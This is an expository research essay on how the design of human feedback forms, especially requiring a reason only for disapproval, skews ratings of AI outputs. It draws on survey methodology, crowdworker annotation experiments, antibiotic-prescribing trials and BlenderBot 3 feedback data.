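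Eckman and Kreuter's 2018 study found a similar trade-off in questions about repeated events. A survey can ask how many employers someone has had and then request details of each one, or it can ask for details of the first employer, then whether there was another, and so on. The second version shows people that each further employer means more questions, but it may also help them remember, because it takes them through their working lives in order. The researchers compared the versions in a web survey of 1,102 people, 679 of whom agreed to let them consult official records. One version produced more accurate counts, and the other produced better answers to the follow-ups.

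AI feedback could be grouped in the same way, by collecting all the verdicts before asking for any reasons. The survey evidence suggests that this might make the verdicts more honest but the reasons vaguer. Memory should be less of a problem than it is for survey respondents recalling past purchases if raters can look at the output again, though rereading it would take extra work.

### When the easy answer is also the agreeable one

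In these surveys, answering yes brings more work, so respondents who want to save effort lean towards no, even though a tendency to agree would favor yes. People say yes less often in the interleafed format, which is the opposite of what a tendency to agree would produce, so it is easier to see that something else is influencing them.

In most of the AI feedback designs described earlier, the two tendencies point in the same direction. Clicking thumbs-up is agreeable and avoids the form. As a rough model, let *a* be the number of percentage points that agreeableness adds to the favourable answer, and *c* the number that people shift to avoid extra work. Then

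share saying yes in a survey = true share + *a* − *c*,

share approving an AI output = true share + *a* + *c*.

If the true share is 60 per cent and each tendency shifts the result by 5 points, the survey will still show 60 per cent because the two errors happen to cancel out. The feedback will show 70 per cent because there the errors add up.

Removing the form for a random half of the raters would measure only *c*. If approval fell from 70 to 65 per cent among them, *c* would be 5 points. To measure *a* as well, a developer would need outputs whose quality she already knew, much as the researchers in Germany needed official records. The model adds the tendencies together, but they may affect each other. A polite rater may be especially glad of an excuse not to complain, so removing the form could also weaken the effect of her politeness.

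The wording of the question could also help to separate acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, from avoidance of follow-up questions. If raters answer "Is this reply correct?", acquiescence favours approval. If they answer "Does this reply contain an error?", it favours disapproval. When a yes to the second question opens a form, the two effects push raters towards opposite answers, as they do in surveys. Changing the wording would address only acquiescence in this narrow sense. A rater who trusts the AI system or dislikes criticising would still lean towards approval with either wording.

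There are other reasons not to apply the survey figures directly to raters. A respondent generally knows whether she has had a part-time job, so she would have to lie to deny it. A rater is often unsure whether an answer is good enough, so she can settle a doubtful case by choosing the verdict that requires less justification without feeling that she has lied. This could make the effect larger. On the other hand, employers may check a paid rater's work and dismiss her for errors, a risk that survey respondents don't face. An ordinary chatbot user can avoid follow-up questions more easily than either of them, by closing the window without rating anything.

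The survey experiments also suggest when the effect should appear. BlenderBot 3 users could not know before their first thumbs-down that it would open a menu, so the menu should not have deterred that first click. If they behaved like respondents in the interleafed format, they would have become less willing to click it again. A developer could look for this decline in feedback logs, but users may also press thumbs-down less after complaining because the bot has improved or because they have given up on it. Workers in the emissions task saw "Enter correct value" beside "Incorrect" from the first table, so any reluctance to reject a figure could have started there.

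## Do annotators reject less when rejecting means more work?

Beck and colleagues tested for this reluctance by letting a random half of their workers reject a figure with a single click, without the typing. The figure appeared in a line above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions other than those from the electricity it buys.)

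### Ten tables and eight groups

The 2,784 workers lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. A week earlier, about 1,200 of them had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. All the workers saw the same ten tables.

The researchers varied two other things at the same time. The AI's first three figures were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, to test whether an early impression of the AI affects later judgments. The other difference was the £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth. With two versions of each of the three features, there were eight groups, and random assignment let the researchers estimate each feature's effect separately.

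Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, because the first three differed between groups by design. Of these seven figures, four were wrong and three were right, whichever group a worker was in. The researchers calculated three rates for each worker:

undercorrection = wrong figures accepted ÷ 4

overcorrection = right figures rejected ÷ 3

accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ 7

A worker who accepts one of the wrong figures and rejects one of the right ones has an undercorrection rate of 25 per cent, an overcorrection rate of 33 per cent and an accuracy of 71 per cent. The scores depend only on her verdicts, so if she rejects a wrong figure and then types in another wrong one, the rejection still counts as correct.

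### Fewer rejections of wrong figures and of right ones

Workers who had to supply the right figure with each rejection rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. The first change lowers accuracy and the second raises it. On balance, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent without it (p = 0.028).

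Beck and colleagues then adjusted for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task in a regression. The requirement was still associated with fewer rejections and less overcorrection, but no longer with a difference in accuracy. The unadjusted comparison is fair because the groups were random, whereas the time a worker spends may depend on whether she has to type, so adjusting for it could hide part of the effect. But the researchers compared four measures across three manipulations, and one p-value of 0.028 among so many is weak evidence of a real gain in accuracy. The safest reading is that the requirement did not make these workers less accurate overall.

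The paper's abstract reports that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but it leaves out the fall in overcorrection and the result for accuracy. The abstract of the journal version, which Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, also omits both. Someone who read only the abstracts would probably conclude that the requirement made the labels worse.

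The shift was also modest. In the body of the paper, the researchers describe "a weak tendency" to save work by underreporting errors. The scoring rules let us estimate the change in overcorrection. If undercorrection had stayed the same, a two-point gain in accuracy over seven tables would have required overcorrection on the three correct tables to fall by about 5 points (2 × 7 ÷ 3). Undercorrection rose, so overcorrection must have fallen further. This estimate is approximate because the paper rounds its percentages.

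The typing could have reduced rejections in more than one way. Some workers may have approved figures they knew were wrong. Others may have gone back to the table to find the right figure and seen that the AI had already given it. Looking again would explain why workers rejected fewer right figures, but not why they accepted more wrong ones. The rise in undercorrection is therefore the better evidence that people were avoiding work, although some may have accepted a wrong figure in good faith after failing to find the right one.

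Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with garbled digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or scope, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the task's rules about which figures count. And 79 per cent of workers misjudged a correct figure from BlackBerry's report. To see that it was correct, they needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Much of the overcorrection in the experiment may therefore come from this one table, where anything that discouraged workers from objecting would have made them more accurate.

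### When fewer rejections make the labels better

Whether a general reluctance to reject does harm depends on how many of the AI's suggestions are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requiring a correction raises undercorrection by 10 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 10, and that an annotator reviews 100 suggestions. If 20 are wrong, she accepts 2 more wrong suggestions and rejects 8 fewer right ones, so 6 more of her verdicts are correct. If 80 are wrong, she accepts 8 more wrong suggestions and rejects 2 fewer right ones, so 6 fewer are correct.

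More generally, let *w* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *u* the rise in undercorrection and *o* the fall in overcorrection. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *w*) × *o* − *w* × *u*.

In the emissions experiment, *w* was four sevenths, or 57 per cent. This high share of errors made the experiment an unfavourable test for the requirement, yet accuracy did not fall. With a more reliable AI system, the same changes in *u* and *o* would have raised accuracy. But those changes might not stay the same, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, and then even a small extra task could make them accept everything.

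Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that in the earlier invented case with 20 wrong suggestions, accepting a wrong suggestion does five times as much damage as rejecting a right one. The 2 extra wrong suggestions she accepts then do 10 units of damage, while accepting 8 more right ones prevents only 8. So the requirement increases the total damage even though it makes her more accurate. This matters most for safety labels, where passing a harmful output as safe will often do more damage than flagging a harmless one.

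The mix of suggestions also affects another main finding, that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Workers sceptical of AI rejected more figures, including more correct ones, but were still more accurate. But four of the seven figures are wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would score 57 per cent, while one who accepted everything would score 43. Sceptics might lose their advantage with a system that is usually right. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

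### The bonus that made no difference

Offering a £0.75 bonus did not improve accuracy. Workers who saw the offer rejected slightly more figures, including correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter. Adding an interaction between the bonus and the typing requirement to the regression hardly changed the main results.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that workers may not have expected to reach the top tenth or may already have been doing their best on a hard task. If every worker had the same chance of winning, the offer was worth 7.5 pence on average, compared with the £1.95 each earned for finishing.

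A formal model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) helps to explain why the size of the reward could matter. A person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself, which costs her an effort λ. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. If she weighs these up rationally, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β).

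Suppose her effort is worth 1 penny, and she gains 5 pence if the answer is right and loses 5 pence if it is wrong. The last term is then 1 ÷ 10, so she accepts the AI's answer even if her own would be up to ten percentage points more likely to be right. If the stakes are ten times as high, she tolerates a difference of only one point. With flat pay and no checks, she has no financial reason to solve the task herself. In the emissions task, λ would measure only the extra work of rejecting, but the trade-off is the same.

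*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in another set of experiments that money did change behaviour. Participants with money at stake were more likely to override the AI's advice, and they answered more accurately when they had that advice. So the null result in the emissions task is better evidence about one small bonus than about payment in general.

The accuracy of the first three figures made no clear difference either. Workers who began with three wrong figures were hardly more suspicious afterwards than those who began with three right ones. They may have judged each table on its own, or they may already have had opinions about AI that three tables were not enough to change.

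The task was also short, taking about nine minutes in all. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. The researchers think that typing corrections might feel more burdensome later in a longer task, but their software did not record the order in which each worker saw the tables, so they could not check whether the reluctance grew. They also warn that the experiment covers only one kind of task and one group of crowdworkers. They say future studies could look at radiologists who review AI readings of scans and loan officers who must write a justification before they can reject an AI recommendation.

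### How screen layout changes labels and models

The emissions experiment tested an idea that two of its researchers had already proposed with a colleague. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labelling data is much like filling in a web survey. In both, people have to understand a question, gather relevant information, form a judgment and fit it to the options, and they can take shortcuts at any step. The paper's list of shortcuts includes motivated misreporting.

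They also describe a survey practice that closely resembles checking an AI's suggestion. Interviewers sometimes remind people of the answer they gave in an earlier round and ask whether it still applies. People tend to say it does, including some who should have updated it. As in the emissions task, agreeing is the quickest way to finish.

Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Surveys mostly ask respondents about themselves and end when the questions run out, whereas labellers judge a long series of similar items and can often continue for as long as they like. They argue for running experiments and do not claim that survey findings will always carry over to labelling, but they could point to one experiment in which a finding had.

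For that experiment, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues asked 917 crowdworkers whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five screen layouts, keeping the definitions and the 3,000 tweets the same, and collected three judgments of each tweet in every layout. They then trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout.

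The table shows how often workers applied each label and how well the resulting models did on unseen tweets, judged against the combined labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy averages a model's success rates on tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
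|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

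Workers flagged the least when both labels were on one screen. In that layout a single tick is enough to move on, so reporting offensive language after ticking "hate speech" takes extra effort. The other layouts require an answer to each question. The result looks like the same reluctance to do extra work, but Kern and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. "Hate speech" always came first in the list, and seeing the labels side by side may have led workers to treat them as alternatives.

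The last two rows also show that workers applied each label less often when they assigned it on their second pass through the tweets. The researchers suspect fatigue but did not test for it separately. If fatigue is the cause, a long session could reduce complaints even when either answer takes a single click.

The researchers use the term annotation sensitivity for the way data collection methods affect the labels and the models trained on them. The one-screen layout produced the weakest model for offensive language, three percentage points behind the best. For hate speech, the models performed more similarly, and the one-screen layout was not the worst. No layout was clearly the best overall, so the researchers recommend using several. Unlike the researchers in the emissions task, they had no official answers to check the labels against, so a higher share of tweets labeled offensive could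 mean that workers overlooked fewer offensive tweets or that they became too quick to object.

This is direct evidence that changing the form can affect a trained model. However, the model was a text classifier, and none of the layouts asked workers for a reason or a correction, so the result does not show how requiring justification affects a reward model.

### Misreporting to get paid work

Crowdworkers sometimes answer falsely to get into a paid study, which is a more obvious reward than avoiding extra work. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many workers misstated details such as their demographics or which products they owned so that they would qualify. Some did so because the study openly stated its eligibility criteria. Others worked out the criteria after being turned away, or from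 experience with similar studies.

A few liars can take most of the places in a study that recruits from a rare group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 workers own a certain device and 5 per cent of the rest pretend to. The study then admits 20 real owners and 49 impostors, even though more than 95 per cent of the workers answered honestly. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites a report on several studies in which between 24 and 83 per cent of respondents were probable impostors. It also describes an experiment in which workers reported the results of virtual dice rolls that affected their pay. The reported results differed from what chance would produce, even when workers could gain little money.

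Beck and colleagues cite Chandler and Paolacci's work as evidence that misreporting also occurs in annotation tasks. The connection is looser than the citation suggests, because the workers in Chandler and Paolacci's studies lied about themselves to get paid work, while an annotator who accepts a wrong figure is trying to do less of the work she already has. Those studies make it plausible that crowdworkers learn how a form works and change their answers accordingly, but we can't infer from them how many would approve a bad AI output to avoid typing a sentence.

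### The missing test on language model feedback

Workers in the emissions task were not judging real AI output. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to give a reason only when they disapprove of a language model's output. Companies may have run such tests on their own products without publishing the results.

The closest published experiment tested the effect of requiring a reason for both acceptances and rejections. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), university students each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions flawed. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a random half also had to justify every decision in writing. Those who wrote justifications accepted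 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among the others. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86 per cent compared with 81 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance.

These students became more willing to reject bad suggestions, whereas the crowdworkers in the emissions task became less willing. We would expect this if people avoid whichever verdict takes more work, since a student who must justify both verdicts saves no work by accepting. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation. For instance, the students were revising their own writing in class, while the crowdworkers were checking numbers for money. A proper test would randomly assign people to three versions of one feedback form that ask for a reason only after disapproval, after either verdict, or never.

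The effect could be larger in language model feedback than in the emissions task if many raters are unsure of their verdicts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people frequently rate AI outputs without holding a settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They did not study the effort of justifying a verdict, so their results do not show how often undecided raters choose the verdict that takes less work.

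## Does having to give a reason improve the judgment or distort it?

A rater who must give a reason has more work to do and becomes accountable for what she writes. She also has to find something she can put into words, which may draw her attention to features that are easy to describe, whether or not they matter most.

It should be possible to tell the three effects apart. If raters are only avoiding effort, replacing the text box with a single click should remove the effect, and it shouldn't matter whether anyone reads the answers. If they care about having to answer for their judgments, a rater whose supervisor sees her complaints should behave differently from one whose complaints go into an anonymous database, even if writing them takes the same effort. An effect on attention should persist even when the form asks for a reason for both approval and disapproval.

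### Doctors who had to explain their prescriptions

A large medical trial tested the effect of asking for reasons for only one of two choices. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that the drugs do not help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tried to discourage this in 47 practices with 248 clinicians. In randomly chosen practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection were prompted to justify it in writing, while those who did not order one were not asked for a reason.

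Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in the practices with the prompt, and from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in the control group. The effect of the prompt is the difference between the two falls:

(23.2 − 5.2) − (24.1 − 13.1) = 7.0 percentage points.

So most of the 18-point fall would probably have happened anyway. All the clinicians had been trained on the guidelines when they enrolled, and may also have been more careful because they were in a study.

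A clinician could leave the box empty, but the patient's record would then show that she had given no justification, and her colleagues could read it. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours of healthcare workers?*, a review of similar experiments, describes the prompt used in a smaller pilot. Clinicians saw a summary of the treatment guidelines and a warning that other clinicians would be able to see their reason. If they cancelled the antibiotic, they did not have to give a reason, and the record did not note a missing justification.

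Cancelling a prescription therefore spared a clinician both the typing and the exposure, so we cannot tell from the trial which of the two she was avoiding. But a clinician who cared only about effort could have kept prescribing and left the box empty, so the fall in prescribing suggests that reputation, or the reminder of the guidelines, had some effect. To separate these influences, the researchers would have needed one group whose reasons nobody else could see and another whose records showed a public note without any request for text.

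Other results make the effect look less dependable. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), which reports the pilot, found no significant link between the justification prompt and inappropriate prescribing, which fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent across the whole study. In the larger trial, prescribing rose again in the year after the 18-month programme ended, according to CIDRAP's news report on the follow-up, *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. Only the clinicians whose rates had been compared with those of top performers still did better than the control group. If writing justifications had taught clinicians when antibiotics are useless, we would expect the improvement to last after the prompt was removed, so it seems more likely that the prompt worked only while it was on the screen.

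The trial's main measure covered only infections for which guidelines advise against antibiotics, so any prescription that the prompt deterred counted as an improvement. Few developers have this advantage, because when a form deters a rater from marking a chatbot's answer as bad, nobody knows in advance whether the answer was bad.

### What people write when they have to

Clinicians often give too little detail for anyone else to assess their reasons. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) collected the text that primary care clinicians in Chicago entered after similar prompts about opioids, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests in older people. The average entry was 29 characters long, and some were as brief as "discussed". Three physicians rated whether each reason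 was clinically appropriate and classed 65 per cent as uncertain. For instance, they could not tell from "kidney stone" whether an opioid was the right choice.

About a third of the time, clinicians entered no reason and accepted the public statement that they had given none. They wrote reasons after 76 per cent of the opioid prompts but only 21 per cent of those about unnecessary tests. Evidently, some clinicians don't mind being seen to give no reason, at least for some decisions. A clinician may think a needless urine test is too minor to defend but that an unexplained opioid prescription looks bad.

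Brown and colleagues describe the prompt as a speed bump that slows the clinician's thinking and also adds social pressure. Ordinary chatbot users don't face that pressure because no colleagues read their complaints, so a compulsory text box mostly just slows their thinking. Paid annotators are more like the clinicians if supervisors review their work.

### Copying out the evidence

Requiring a reason for every verdict can improve judgments considerably. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version workers gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. For the search "dogs for adoption", one worker rejected an animal sanctuary's page and supported the verdict with a line that offered pigs.

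The researchers collected five judgments of each of 700 pages in both versions and compared them with expert verdicts, treating each page as either relevant or not. They ignored the copied sentences at this stage, so any gain had to come from asking for them.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
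| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Three workers who supplied excerpts came close to 90 per cent, better than five who did not. Both versions paid 5 cents a page, so asking for excerpts produced better labels for less money.

The small difference in time applies to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, who were 8 per cent of the workforce but did about half of the judging. The version with excerpts took these workers noticeably longer when they started, and anyone who judged only two or three pages never got past that stage. McDonnell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which trusted annotators typically took twice as long when they had to mark the evidence for their labels. They suggest that experienced workers read the page and form a view in either version, and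 that the excerpt only makes this explicit.

They had predicted the gain in accuracy for two reasons. Finding a believable excerpt for a random verdict should take about as much work as doing the task honestly, so cheating no longer saves time. Workers may also fear getting caught, because anyone can check an excerpt against the page. The experiment does not separate these explanations from greater attention. It also does not rule out self-selection, since workers on Mechanical Turk choose their tasks and careless ones may have skipped the version that asked for more work at the same pay.

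When the researchers discarded judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts for the same page, the combined accuracy rose from 92 to 96 per cent. They also had further workers check a colleague's verdict and excerpt, and explain in their own words why they agreed or disagreed. These reviewers corrected 82 per cent of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. In the emissions task, by contrast, workers who had to type only when they disagreed let more errors through. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers had a quotation in front of them and were checking a person's work, but it shows that people asked to review a finished judgment do not necessarily accept it uncritically.

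*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) also reports more reliable judgments, based on a set of more than 10,000. It comes from mostly the same team and describes the same task on the same platform, so it is better read as a fuller account than as an independent replication. The group had already used the design to collect roughly 25,000 judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018).

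Even here, workers may have found it harder to justify calling a page irrelevant than calling it relevant. One sentence can show that a page is relevant, but a worker who thinks it irrelevant has to find a quotation to show that something is missing. The researchers let workers type a fixed phrase when nothing in the text supported their verdict, and workers did so in about a tenth of cases.

### When explaining a preference spoils it

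Asking for reasons can make judgments of taste worse, because taste is harder to explain than relevance, which is fairly easy to argue about when the evidence is on the page. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote why they had chosen their university subject.

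The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among students who had written reasons, the correlation was 0.11. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who had analysed their reasons again departed further from expert opinion, as did a third group who had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons judge by features that are easy to name, while people who evaluate many attributes come to see all the options as similar.

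A feedback form could have the same effect. Suppose a user dislikes a reply because it is long-winded and dodges her question, but the menu offers only "incorrect", "offensive" and "unsafe". She finds that none of these fits and may decide that the reply wasn't so bad. If she had pressed thumbs-down without having to give a reason, the developer would have learned that something was wrong, though not what.

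The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most students in the jam study tasted all five jams before explaining any of their ratings, so they may have been describing blurred memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed better with the experts. Five students are too few to prove the point, but the objection is fair, though it applies less to raters who can look at an AI's answer again while they explain their verdict. The jam experiment doesn't appear to have a published direct replication. The closest support comes from Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), who let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons chose different posters from the others and were less happy with them three weeks later.

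Newell and Shanks also mention that the students' written reasons matched their own ratings very closely. A developer who checked feedback data by comparing the reasons with the ratings would have found no problem, even though the ratings bore almost no relation to the experts'.

People can even explain choices they did not make. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), researchers invited supermarket shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and pick the one they preferred. They then secretly swapped the samples and asked the shoppers to try their choice again and say why they had chosen it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person made a considered judgment.

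More recent work has found that people describe their own choices more accurately than earlier work suggested. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had online participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and traffic noise. Afterwards the participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated at 0.80 or more with the weights the researchers inferred from the choices, and at 0.57 in a version with real films. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice.

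The two lines of research are compatible. The renters were given nine named attributes, while the students tasted jam and had to come up with the categories themselves. Morris and colleagues also did not test whether explaining a choice changes it. A rater who rejects an answer because it contains a false date is like the renters, since she can point to the error. A rater who finds a poem lifeless is more like the students, and requiring a reason is more likely to distort her judgment.

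### Explaining an opinion that isn't there

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters construct an opinion while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such raters have no settled opinion for an explanation to reveal or distort. The researchers examined repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of scores for AI replies. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and the AI's polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because such a reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

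Among 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 an opinion made up on the spot. These shares do not measure how common such ratings are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also classified the cases by their own reading of the content, and inattention could explain some of the differences. They reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks.

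In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, the less consistent half of the annotators also gave lower ratings, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if undecided raters do lean towards "harmless", a form that asks for a reason only after a "harmful" rating would push them further in that direction.

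Requiring a reason might make such ratings more consistent, but that consistency could be misleading. If every rater uses the same easily stated criterion, such as whether an answer cites a source, their scores will agree more without measuring quality any better. McDonnell and colleagues could rule this out because they compared ratings with expert verdicts and found that accuracy rose along with agreement. Developers who ask raters whether a reply is tactful have no such verdicts to check against.

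### The case for making disapproval harder

There is a respectable argument for charging more for disapproval on purpose. Suppose a company withdraws an answer from its help pages as soon as one user marks it as wrong. A mistaken complaint deprives every later reader of a good answer, whereas the next reader may well report a fault that this one missed. If a false disapproval does three times as much harm as a false approval, and *p* is the probability that the answer is bad, a user should disapprove only when

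*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3,

which means when she is more than 75 per cent sure. Left to herself she may click as soon as she thinks the answer is more likely bad than good. A short form would put her off in the doubtful cases and so move her threshold in the right direction. The antibiotic trial is the best evidence for this view: the guidelines had established which action was usually the mistake, the prompt made that action more trouble, and there were fewer mistakes.

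How far the threshold moves depends on the rater, however. Let *s* be how much she minds being wrong in either direction, and *c* how much she minds filling in the form. She disapproves when *p* × *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *s* + *c*, which simplifies to

*p* > ½ + *c* ÷ 2*s*.

If the form bothers her half as much as being wrong does, her threshold is 75 per cent, as the company wanted. A user who cares twice as much as she does about being right has a threshold of 62.5 per cent. A user who cares half as much as she does has a threshold of 100 per cent and never disapproves, so that user's approvals contain no information. This is a simplified model and not a finding, but it shows why no single form can produce the same threshold for people who differ in how much they care about being right.

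### Who is willing to write?

The defence assumes that the complaints people drop are mostly mistaken. In an invented example, 100 users would press thumbs-down if it took one click, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly. The company then adds a compulsory text box to thumbs-down, and users who don't want to write press thumbs-up instead. Losing a mistaken complaint prevents three times as much harm as losing a justified one causes.

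| Who still disapproves | Justified complaints left | Mistaken complaints left | Share justified | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 40 | 10 | 80% | 40 − 30 = +10 |
| 80% of those who are right, 40% of those who are wrong | 64 | 8 | 89% | 16 − 36 = −20 |
| 40% of those who are right, 80% of those who are wrong | 32 | 16 | 67% | 48 − 12 = +36 |

If willingness to write is unrelated to being right, the box does harm here even though mistaken complaints are three times as damaging. If they were five times as damaging, the box would reduce harm by 10 units, but removing the thumbs-down button altogether would reduce it by 20. So if a box deters both groups equally, the company would always do better either to drop it or to stop taking complaints. The defence works only if people who are right are more willing to write than people who are wrong.

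When users must give a reason for disapproval, the complaints that remain are probably sometimes more accurate. A user who has caught a false date can easily explain the error, while one with a vague suspicion may find that she has nothing to write and reconsider. The complaints that remain may also come from the people who mind most, which helps if what annoys them is also what matters. But whether somebody writes a reason also depends on things that don't make her verdict more accurate, such as how much time she has, whether she is typing on a phone, whether the form is in her first language, and whether a supervisor might hold the complaint against her. An expert who sees at once that an answer is wrong may also be the person least willing to spend three minutes explaining it without pay.

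The direct evidence is limited. In the emissions task, requiring a correction discouraged justified rejections as well as mistaken ones. In Brown and colleagues' study, clinicians wrote reasons far more often for some kinds of order than for others, and most of the reasons did not show whether the clinicians were right.

A text box is also likely to skew feedback towards faults that are easy to describe. A user can report a garbled number in three words but may need a paragraph to explain why a legal argument fails. If users give up on the longer explanations, the developer loses the complaints she needed a person to make, while still receiving ones that software could perhaps have produced.

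A developer who fears mistaken complaints can instead keep disapproval to one click and act only after a second person has checked the complaint. Her decision then depends on whether someone else sees the fault, rather than on whether the first rater felt like writing about it. The gains that McDonnell and colleagues found from asking for reasons also don't require making disapproval harder to give than approval, since their workers had to justify every judgment.

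## Is voluntary feedback skewed towards praise or towards complaint?

Paid raters usually have to judge everything they see, whereas chatbot users can skip rating and mostly do. Users rate a response only when their wish to be heard outweighs the effort, so the ratings a company receives depend on both how strongly users feel and how much work each button takes. Someone who has just been misled may be angry enough to fill in a form, while someone who got a good answer already has what they wanted and moves on. Complaints can therefore be over-represented even when they take more work than praise.

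Suppose a chatbot gives 800 good replies and 200 bad ones. Users press thumbs-up on 2 per cent of the good replies and thumbs-down, which requires a form, on 6 per cent of the bad ones. The company receives 16 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 57 per cent for a bot whose replies are good 80 per cent of the time. If the company removes the form and users then press thumbs-down on 10 per cent of the bad replies, approval falls to 44 per cent. The form deters two in five complaints, but it brings the approval rate closer to the truth because it partly offsets users' greater tendency to rate bad replies than good ones.

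Complaints are over-represented if users are more likely to give a bad reply a thumbs-down than to give a good reply a thumbs-up. If disapproving takes extra effort, complaints will be rarer than they would otherwise be, but not necessarily rarer than praise.

### What BlenderBot 3's users clicked

Both of these rates can be estimated for BlenderBot 3, the Meta chatbot whose thumbs-down button opened a menu of reasons. Xu and colleagues counted users' reactions between August and November 2022, and had crowdworkers judge samples of the messages that users had liked, disliked or ignored. Multiplying the counts by the shares that the crowdworkers judged good or bad gives rough totals of good and bad messages, rounded here to the nearest hundred.

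| User's reaction | Messages | Good, according to crowdworkers | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 2,176,300 | 461,600 |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 46,100 | 5,300 |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 14,200 | 12,500 |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 8,300 | 13,300 |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% | 3,700 | 1,500 |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
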